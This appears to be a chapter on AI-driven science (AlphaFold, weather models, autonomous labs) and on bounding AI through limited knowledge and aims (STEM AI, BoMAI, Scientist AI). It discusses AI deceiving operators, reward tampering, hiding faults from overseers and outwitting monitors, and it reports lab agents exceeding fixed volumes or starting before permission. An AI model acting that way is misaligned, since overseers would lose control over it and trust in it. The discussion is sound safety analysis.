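Running a simulator can take a lot of computing, so scientists sometimes run it many times and train a neural network on those runs to predict the result directly from the starting state. The network is a fast approximation of the simulator's equations. Scientists can also train a network on measurements alone, without equations.

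The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) works with all these approaches. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves the equations of the atmosphere. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned from decades of reconstructed weather, in which a physics model filled the gaps between observations, so it partly approximates the equations and partly models the data. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes a newer project that makes forecasts directly from observations.

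Whether a predictor is based on the laws of physics or is a network trained on data affects where it is likely to fail. The laws of physics still hold in weather that nobody has seen before, but a network may have learned patterns that hold only in weather like its training data.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold learned from data to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what it does in a cell. Finding one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). AlphaFold2, which DeepMind released in 2021, takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts the position of each one, with a confidence score. It relies heavily on related proteins in other organisms, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution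 probably touch in the folded protein.

Researchers measure the accuracy of protein structure prediction in a contest held every two years, in which they predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their measured positions. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020, which was about the score the judges considered as good as an experiment. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had solved about 130,000 in fifty years.

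AlphaFold2's predictions have known faults. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached.

Hill and Stein found that experimenters kept publishing protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release, but changed how they worked. In the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the shape, which is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. For proteins with no similar structure solved by experiment, more than half of the researchers who reported a starting structure were using an AlphaFold prediction by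 early 2024.

Other basic research also shifted towards proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2. Papers on these proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on proteins that had one, and the gap reached 35 to 40% in 2024. A laboratory studying fertilisation in zebrafish had found a protein on the egg but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2's predicted structure for a little-known sperm protein suggested that three sperm proteins together bind the egg protein, and experiments supported the idea.

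The hoped-for rise in drug research has not appeared. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of small molecules against proteins, an early step in finding a drug, and saw no shift by 2024 towards proteins with newly predicted shapes. Their estimate is noisy, and companies keep much of this work private. A likely reason for the lack of a shift is that drug developers also need to know what a protein does in a disease, which its shape alone does not reveal.

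Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favourable result from the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. The total number of structures could stay flat despite this difference if, for example, the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold2 first. DeepMind also supported the study. Even so, the Innovation Growth Lab found only a moderate and mixed effect on applied outcomes such as patents and clinical articles, which fits Hill and Stein's result.

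### Weather forecasts

A weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state over the coming days. ECMWF has issued forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, since 25 February 2025. AIFS produces a 15-day forecast in minutes, and for most variables its errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics model, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. It can forecast rain up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but tends to underestimate the storms' strength. The physics model provides finer detail, with a grid spacing of 9 km compared with 31 km for AIFS.

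A weather model's average accuracy doesn't show how well it forecasts the extremes that people most need to know about. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three AI models trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its record for that calendar month, including more than 160,000 heat records. The AI models mostly beat ECMWF's physics model on ordinary weather, but the physics model did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length.

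The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The models also tended to make errors on the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as with proof checkers that share faults.

Learned models can sometimes predict an unprecedented event. GraphCast forecast the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did not test AIFS, and Gascón, Haiden and Vannière of ECMWF still describe its performance on extremes as an open question in *Forecasting extremes* (2026). *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that building physical constraints into the network substantially improved AIFS's rain forecasts. ECMWF (2026) plans to combine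 AI with physical models rather than replace them.

### New materials

Materials models predict whether a proposed crystal would be stable. DeepMind's GNoME listed about 380,000 promising candidates, far more than anyone could make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a random sample and, as 404 Media reported, found none that was credible, new and useful, though they expected the full list to contain some. GNoME had predicted stability, not usefulness, so part of their complaint was about calling the crystals "materials".

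AI may not be the best way to make such a list. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) compared four generative AI methods with an older technique that swaps ions in known compounds. The older technique was better at producing new, stable materials, but many of them closely resembled known ones, and the AI methods were better at finding new kinds of structure.

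Making the predicted materials is a stronger test. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was originally reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds from computer predictions. In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues checked the measurements by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

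Protein and weather models were built on a body of earlier research that few other fields can match. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that the experimental data behind AlphaFold took 100,000 years of doctoral students' work, and notes that AI weather models needed over fifty years of earlier work on simulators and on combining them with sensor data. A field without such research can't produce a model as successful as AlphaFold just by training a larger network.

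### Why predictions have no kernel

A proof contains everything that a checker needs, but nothing in a predicted structure shows that the real protein has that shape. Software can reject some impossible predictions, such as two atoms in the same place or a negative amount of rain, but a prediction can pass all these tests and still be wrong, so someone has to measure the real thing. This takes weather services little extra work because they collect observations every day anyway, but a materials scientist has to make the crystal first.

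The lack of a checker causes most trouble when people use a model to search for something exceptional. Suppose a chemist wants the best of many possible drugs. Their true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The model's prediction is the true score plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 10. The chemist picks the candidate with the highest prediction *p*. On average its true score is

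50 + (*p* − 50) × 10² / (10² + 10²),

so half of the apparent advantage is error. The last column of the table adds a rare fault, which makes one prediction in 10,000 a further 100 points too high.

| Candidates searched | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true score | Winner's true score if the model has the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | 61 |
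| 1,000,000 | 119 | 84 | 68 |

(All figures are averages, and the predicted scores are for the model without the fault.)

With ordinary errors, a larger search still finds better drugs, but the predictions become more inflated. With the rare fault, searching 10,000 candidates gives a worse result than searching 100, because the larger search will probably include a faulty prediction and rank it first. This can happen without bad intent, as it can when a prover exploits a fault in its checker.

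Testing more than one candidate helps a lot. If the chemist accurately measures the top 20 out of a million and the model's errors are ordinary, the best of them has a true score of about 94, close to the 99 that a perfect model would give. If the model has the rare fault, all 20 will probably be faulty predictions, with an average predicted score of about 170 and an average measured score of about 60, so the chemist would at least discover the fault.

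The chemist could also search only among compounds similar to known ones, where the model's errors are probably smaller, but the compounds found would be less novel, as with the ion-swapping method. If a drug model has a ceiling like the one in the weather models, its predictions for the best candidates will be too low, and a search may miss them.

### A laboratory in one room

Experiments correct a model's errors, which is a reason to let an AI order them itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle of a self-driving laboratory, in which software summarises what is known, selects the next experiment and turns it into instructions, and machines carry them out. The AI in this cycle has actuators and can affect the room around it. A wrong command can break equipment or create a hazard, which is more serious than a false sentence.

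Mateusz gives a drug-search assistant as an example of a bounded system. It would read the literature, decide which families of molecules to search, and test candidates in glassware or on organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown tissue. It would need to understand chemistry papers, design tests and correct faults as they occurred. It should not be good at predicting or persuading people, or know enough computer engineering to copy itself to another machine. A trusted person or a non-AI program would have to check that each experiment was safe before it ran. Promising drugs would still go through long trials on animals and people, partly because a search that optimizes too strongly might select a molecule that only looks good.

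The assistant's job is hard to reconcile with the abilities it is forbidden to have. Mateusz wants it to search the internet, which is full of information about people and computers and is also a way to reach them. Instead of training such a specialist, the automated laboratories of the past two years have used general models and limited what those models can order.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built one of the largest. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and gave it the task of making proteins more cheaply without living cells. The method mixes DNA with lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and a range of other chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how each round worked:

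1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, choosing the mixture for most of the wells.
2. A program checked each design against the available chemicals, the permitted volumes and the required controls.
3. Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plate and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each well had made.
4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

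Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 of these plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure put smaller amounts of both into every well. Those smaller amounts alone explain well over half of the fall in cost per litre, though GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein from less. Results also jumped in the fourth round, just after staff had improved the lysate and DNA and given GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the earlier recipe. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the savings are for one protein and may not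 carry over to others. When Ginkgo tried one of the mixtures on twelve other proteins, sensitive tests detected nine.

The reagents and equipment kept the direct effects small. Each well held 20 millionths of a litre, so all 480 plates together held less than four litres. GPT-5 could use only chemicals that staff had stocked. It suggested more than 20 others, and people decided which to buy. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions for the instruments, so GPT-5 could choose mixtures but not control how a robot arm moved. From the fourth round, GPT-5 could also reach beyond the room through internet access, which is much harder to limit than a shelf of chemicals.

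The checking program let through two badly flawed plates, though neither did any harm in this case. In one, GPT-5 had overfilled the wells by changing a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and staff added a rule against this. In the other, a mistake in converting units left nothing but two sugars in each well.

If a person had approved every experiment, as Mateusz's proposal allows, one reviewer spending five minutes per mixture would have needed about 61 forty-hour weeks. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate approach tried at a laboratory in Toronto. People prepared 28 reactions for making a dye, and an AI agent chose which to measure next and interpreted the results. A chemist approved the goal, the method, the allowed samples and the maximum number of measurements once, at the start. The agent then worked for up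 to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

Every request still had to pass software checks before it reached the instrument. The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or postponed 12 requests, including an attempt to start measuring before the researcher gave permission. In later replays with the same data and Claude Opus 5, the agent typically measured the best reaction on about its seventh try, compared with an average of 14.5 tries for a random order. Random order is a weak baseline, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with standard statistical methods for choosing experiments.

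Twenty minutes into the work, the researcher wanted more measurements, but the software couldn't amend an approved plan. The new limit went straight into the campaign's record without formal approval. Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign.

The Toronto checks also covered only whether a request was within the approved limits, not whether the experiment was chemically hazardous. This was reasonable while people mixed the reactions themselves. Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose what to mix, and suggest adding a separate hazard check before approval. Broad knowledge would be a poor substitute for that check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites tests on atomic-force microscopes in which AI systems that answered questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. Even a competent system that stayed within its limits could make something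 harmful if the ingredients were available and someone took the product out of the room.

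## Limiting what the system knows and what it is trained to pursue

The checks in the Boston and Toronto laboratories, like many sandboxes and proof checkers, were external barriers around a general model. Limits on what a model knows and pursues are part of the model itself, so they still apply if an external barrier fails. They are also harder to set, because developers can influence them only through training, which gives much less control than disconnecting a network cable.

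### Science without people

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a simple version called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals for signs that it is thinking about anything outside its sandbox. The model might become very good at mathematics or chemistry while learning little about human beings.

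A system that knows nothing about people can hardly deceive its operators, because it cannot predict what they will notice and believe. It is also less likely to work out that people are training it, and therefore less likely to behave well only until the training ends. However, it could not do any job that involves people, and its users would have to put every question in technical terms.

STEM AI still needs a capable learner that has not already learned about the rest of the world. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, suggests how to get one. Developers would start with an AI that can improve other AI systems, though nobody understands how it works inside. They would ask it for the smallest system that can still learn any subject from suitable lessons, rather than for a smarter one. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how much information a system contains.)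 Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the smallest learner should lack it. Infants show that a good learner can start without knowing any words. The smallest learner should also lack any specific plan for the outside world, since such a plan depends on specific facts.

Teachers then control everything the learner receives. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. They could teach one copy to prove theorems and another to design hypersonic aircraft. Teachers can easily withhold facts that the learner could not infer, such as the vocabulary of a language. Logic and much of computer science are harder to withhold because a good reasoner can work them out from nothing, and Drexler expects even the smallest learner to contain them in some form.

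Most research data fall between these extremes. Drexler concedes that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" what a system could infer from informal samples of world knowledge. The system could also learn from its jobs. A long series of aircraft designs, for instance, would reveal the density of the air and the size of the passengers. Drexler proposes wiping the system's memory between jobs and carrying over only compact results, such as theorems or circuits. Developers could also shrink the system again after teaching it, to remove its ability to learn. He warns that people could still combine safe specialist systems into a dangerous one.

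### Medicine as bare facts

*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketches a similar scheme. An AI too weak to be dangerous reads medical papers and rewrites their findings in a special-purpose language. Developers then train a new AI only on the rewritten facts. MIRI would not train even a biology-only model on the original papers, because they mention the wider world and reveal a lot about how their authors think.

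Suppose a paper reports that 24 volunteers at a hospital in Lyon took 50 mg of a drug every day for 28 days, that their blood pressure fell by nine points, and that this surprised the authors. The weak AI would pass on the drug, dose, duration, number of volunteers and result, but drop Lyon and the surprise. The remaining numbers would still contain clues about human habits. Across thousands of such records, doses are usually round numbers, because people count in tens, and treatments often last a multiple of seven days, because people plan in weeks.

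MIRI raises a general version of this objection to its own scheme. It writes that medical facts are "shadows cast by a larger world", and that no AI can keep getting better at reasoning about them without starting to infer that world. General intelligence also helps solve some medical problems, so developers who keep improving a system at medicine will eventually make it more generally intelligent.

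The scheme is therefore a way for a project to get further before its AI becomes dangerous. MIRI thinks knowledge of programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory would make a system dangerous sooner than knowledge of medicine would. (Game theory is mathematics, so a strong learner could rediscover it, as Drexler's argument about logic implies.) A project might find cures for cancer before its AI showed any warning sign, but it would have to stop at the first sign. MIRI's standard for a warning sign is strict, since it counts behaviour that Claude 3 Opus already showed in 2024. MIRI also rules out the usual practice of trying fixes until the sign disappears, because that may only teach a system to hide the problem.

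MIRI does not recommend trying any of this. It thinks the project would be extremely dangerous even with the right people in charge, and that very few people would be suitable. Its argument shows that limiting what a system knows must fail at some level of capability, but not which level. AlphaFold is far below that level. MIRI says it is only guessing about whether a system that could cure most cancers would also be below it.

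### Removing a subject from the training data

Filtering experiments have so far removed much smaller subjects than the human race. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help with biological weapons. The models did no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained them further on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

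This resistance makes a limit on knowledge useful once other barriers have failed. A thief who copies a model can retrain it to stop refusing questions, but has to work much harder to teach it something it never learned. However, O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in their prompts. A filtered model with a search engine is therefore much less limited than one in a sealed sandbox.

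*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests whether filtering works less well on larger models, which might infer more of what was removed. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. This is mildly reassuring about MIRI's concern that a system could infer a missing subject from the shadows it leaves in the remaining data. But the models were small and did not reason at length, as a strong system would to reconstruct a missing subject.

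The developers of a STEM AI would have to do the reverse, keeping a few subjects and discarding the rest. Because people appear in almost everything that people write, this filter would remove most of the text that language models learn from. It is unclear how much of their ability the models would lose as a result.

### Narrow skills that depend on broader ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025) give a reason to think the loss could be large. They trained small neural networks on an artificial puzzle about parity, meaning whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input had 64 ordinary bits and four switches. Each switch stood for a fixed group of four bits, and the network had to discover the groups from examples. The answer was the parity of one switch's four bits when only that switch was on, and the parity of all 16 bits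 in the four groups when every switch was on.

Of 40 networks trained on both the four easy tasks and the hard one, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. None of the 40 learned it when trained on the hard task alone.

Parity is hard to learn because a guess that is wrong about even one bit does no better than chance, so a network gets no signal that it is close. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four small groups only has to combine four answers. Depth seems to help a network combine earlier results. Networks with a single hidden layer have less room to do this. They learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

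Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to be trained on a library of books. But some scientific skills may have the same structure. For example, a model might need ordinary reading skills and common sense before it can learn to follow a chemistry paper. In that case, training it only on chemistry would not be enough.

If so, developers could train a broad model first and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting neurons or other parts that matter little to the chosen task and then briefly retraining what is left. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one.

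On images of handwritten even digits, pruning needed fewer training examples than the other methods to reach 97% accuracy at a given network size. It was also the only one of these methods to work consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. On Python code, pruning a Llama model of about a billion parameters took much less data than either alternative.

These results are about efficiency, whereas a safety limit requires that the unwanted skills be gone. In networks that had learned two unrelated parity tasks, a little retraining after pruning for one task often brought back some of the other. Further training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero removed the second task so thoroughly that retraining could not recover it. In the Llama experiment, Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned model could still do. Deleting parts of that model at random also worked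 about as well as choosing them carefully, so the skills for Python did not seem to occupy a separate set of neurons that developers could keep.

Another drawback of pruning is that the general model has to exist first. Its developers must contain it while they prune it, and anyone who steals it at that stage gets all of its abilities. Training a model only on filtered data avoids that stage.

Whether specialists still match general models depends on the field. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent system in any domain was a general one. AlphaFold and the AI weather models were already exceptions, but the claim was right about mathematics and programming. Even specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 began as general models and were then trained on proofs, and general models went on to produce most of the celebrated proofs of 2026. Specialists seem to do best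 where there is plenty of data in the form of sequences or measurements. Elsewhere the comparison is not quite fair to them, because developers have spent far more on general models than on any model confined to science. Michaud and colleagues end with an uncertainty about how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract a few of them, but if it relies on a single method of reasoning for everything, a narrow model of equal strength may not be possible.

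### BoMAI and the closed door

Limits on aims could make a broad model acceptable, because a system that knows how to manipulate people might have no reason to do it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a system with no incentive to affect the outside world. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and it works in episodes:

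1. A human operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. After each message, the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If anyone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends at once, and every remaining step earns 0.
4. The door opens only after the computer has recorded all the rewards.

BoMAI chooses its messages to maximise the total reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a maximum reward of 1, and helpful answers would earn 80 in total. If BoMAI instead persuades the operator to leave at step 30 to do something on its behalf, the episode ends and it earns at most 30. Even if the operator then changes the outside world as BoMAI intended, this can't affect its reward for that episode.

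BoMAI also has to learn how the world works, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses the messages while BoMAI watches. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because it would draw every possible conclusion from what it sees.

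The weak point is what BoMAI believes about its reward. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types or, equally, the number the computer's memory finally holds, which somebody could alter after the door opens. Both theories fit all the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI held the second theory, it would have a reason to influence the outside world after all.

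Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, needing 100 extra cells makes a theory about 10³⁰ times less likely at the start. A theory that predicts rewards from the operator's typing only has to model the room while the door is closed, but one that predicts them from later tampering also has to model the outside world, which should take more memory.

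The safety theorem is that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on theories in which outside influence earns it nothing. The two main assumptions are that the true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers from the start, and that every sufficiently accurate theory of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. In support of the second, Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is suggestive, but games are very different from a sealed room with a person in it.

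The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build. It would have to consider something like every world that a computer could simulate to be sure of including the true one, and Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "not remotely tractable". The theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes BoMAI needs before it is safe. Until then, it may still predict that influencing the outside world would increase its reward.

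It is also uncertain how much of the result would carry over to neural networks. BoMAI maximises the episode's reward because its designers wrote it to do so, whereas a neural network trained on reward may learn a different goal. Ending every episode by the time the door opens removes one incentive to learn a long-range goal, but does not prevent a network from learning one.

Keeping the operator in a closed room also limits BoMAI's usefulness for research. The operator must grade each answer before leaving, so BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, and an answer's correctness matters only as far as the operator can judge it. The computer in the room could check a proof, but the evidence needed to judge a new drug would arrive years after the episode. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive its operator about an answer, but argue that people can recover from this, for example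 by asking in the next episode for the best case against the last proposal.

### Scientist AI

In their 2025 paper on the risks of superintelligent agents, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different way to limit what a system pursues. Their Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no preference about what happens. It is now the main project of LawZero, a Montréal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director. Unlike STEM AI, it would learn about people from much the same text as an ordinary language model. It would need that knowledge to judge whether another AI's actions would hurt anyone, which is one of its intended jobs.

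The data reach the model in a different form, though. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Bengio used the example of people who say the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text that makes this claim as its author would. Scientist AI would receive the text as a record that a certain person made the claim. Only a small part of the data, such as measurements and proved theorems, would enter as facts. To explain why someone said the Earth is flat, the model would also have to estimate the probability that the claim is true. That probability should stay low, because a false belief shared by a group of people explains the records better than a flat Earth does. Users could then ask about the Earth itself instead of about what people say.

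The target of training is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to a statement *y* in a context *x*, given a set of starting assumptions and the data *D*:

P(*y* | *x*, *D*).

A second component proposes possible explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. LawZero's *Research* describes the pair as a generator and a neutral estimator. Separating them allows the system to consider imaginative hypotheses without relying on the generator to assess whether they are true.

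*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the formal safety case. Its central requirement is that training never reward a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and may not choose between versions based on the real-world results of using them. They can add later observations of its answers' effects to the data for a future model, but only as ordinary records.

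This matters because a predictor can steer the outcome and still be accurate. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the forecast itself influences the move. If the predictor gives "up" a probability anywhere between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore push the number towards 50 by giving "up" a 75% chance whenever the number is below 50 and a 25% chance whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. If the situation is symmetric around zero, their condition rules this out, because a predictor with no stake in the outcome must treat 50 and −50 alike. The condition still allows the predictor to push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. When several forecasts would each come true, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code that people can audit.

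### What the safety case proves

In use, a guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much, compared with giving no answer. Bengio and colleagues measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the log-odds by about 2.3. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit in total. The theorem is

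probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by how far they fall short of the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, measured among untrained networks with random settings. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any band. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

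The proof is a few lines long because it only averages over the bands. The more important claim is that *C* and *R* are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training points towards harm, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many errors that all served the same end. In their illustration, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 healthy users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

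The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ does, and errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies, so the share of such predictors might be closer to 1%. Proof checkers and weather models that share faults raise the same problem. Drawing networks at random would not settle the question, because almost all of them would be very inaccurate, and the important bands are those of accurate predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous predictors, and acknowledge that a search could show that *R* is not small but could not confirm that it is.

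A further assumption is that even a perfect predictor would stay within the total limit. Suppose the guardrail released 1,000 answers, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If the effects added up, the odds of harm would grow about 22,000-fold, and a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Developers of a real system would have to show that this could not happen.

Bengio and colleagues also specify what tagging the data must achieve but give no method for doing it. Their claims about accuracy hold only with enough data and computing. The guarantee is also limited to what the data support. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect predictor would not identify it as poisonous. The theorem does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several predictors working together, or agents that people build around the predictor.

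LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but the guardrail still makes the system less useful in exchange for safety, because it withholds answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system will probably reject a request when it is unsure whether the request is harmful. Researchers who work on viruses or toxins could expect many rejections.

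### Whether it can work, and in time

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the 2025 proposal, argues that a system that never acts cannot do science well. Two things can occur together because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of the choice of sample. Data from passive observation often cannot show which, so scientists intervene to find out. A commenter replied that some assumptions about causes are easy to obtain, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system that relies on what people have written about causes is indexing knowledge rather than doing science.

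The author is right that observation has limits, but goes too far in calling the task impossible. The scientific record contains many interventions, including many thousands of randomised trials, and a predictor can learn from them. It could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, for people to carry out. This would be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, and the author's more practical claim is that LawZero will always be behind developers who let their systems explore.

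The response also objects that a model trained on human text may learn to play a malicious character. LawZero's answer is to tag claims, which depends on the model learning that facts about the world explain the text better than facts about what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption that experiments should test.

Wiblin, who conducted the April interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a version as capable as the leading models would cost billions. Bengio expects such a version to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, since only the data format and the training objective change. A developer that used it to monitor an existing agent would still have to pay for both. Bengio thinks a system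 that only judges harm could be smaller, but Wiblin pointed out that an agent might outwit a much less intelligent monitor.

Bengio proposes starting with a rough version and improving it for as long as time allows. One quick route is to fine-tune an existing language model, though he acknowledges that the mathematics would probably not apply to the first systems. The theorem behind the safety case measures *R* among networks with random settings, which have no learned knowledge or goals. Fine-tuning would instead start from a network that had already learned to imitate people, and dangerous predictors might be much more common among networks similar to that one.

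## How much faster research goes when people must carry the results out

Scientist AI would leave its experiments to people, and so would a sealed prover or a simulator with no laboratory attached. However fast such a system works, people's share of the research takes as long as before. Duraisamy borrows a formula from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, to work out the effect on the whole. If a share *f* of research time is work that the system can do, and it does that work *s* times faster, the whole goes

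1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. The part below the line is the new duration as a fraction of the old one.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on calculations that a bounded system can do 100 times faster. The calculations now take half a day and everything else still takes 50 days, so the project goes about twice as fast.

| Share of the work the system can do | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
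|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once a system is fast, making it faster speeds up research very little unless it already does nearly all the work. Giving it a larger share of the work helps more. With *s* = 100 and *f* = 50%, raising *f* to 60% increases the overall speed by about a quarter, while making the system infinitely fast increases it by 1%.

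### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares two ways of doing the same project, but researchers with a fast system would probably do a different project, because they could do far more of the work that the system speeds up. In the earlier example of a chemist searching for a drug, going from 10,000 candidates to a million raised the winner's true score from 77 to 84, a modest improvement for a hundred times as much searching.

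Choosing better experiments can save much more. Suppose the project's other 50 days go to ten five-day experiments, and better calculations show that only two are needed. The project then takes ten and a half days, nearly ten times faster, even though each experiment still takes five days. Duraisamy acknowledges that the proportions could shift in this way.

AI also lets researchers take up projects that nobody would have paid for otherwise. A laboratory that could never spare three engineers for a year to modernise its old software might spare one for a fortnight. The formula does not count this gain, because the project would not have happened without AI.

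Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It leaves out the new work of writing instructions for the system and checking its output. If people spend a tenth of the original project time on this, a system that does 90% of the original work 100 times faster makes the whole project 4.8 times faster instead of 9.2.

### Rough values for four fields

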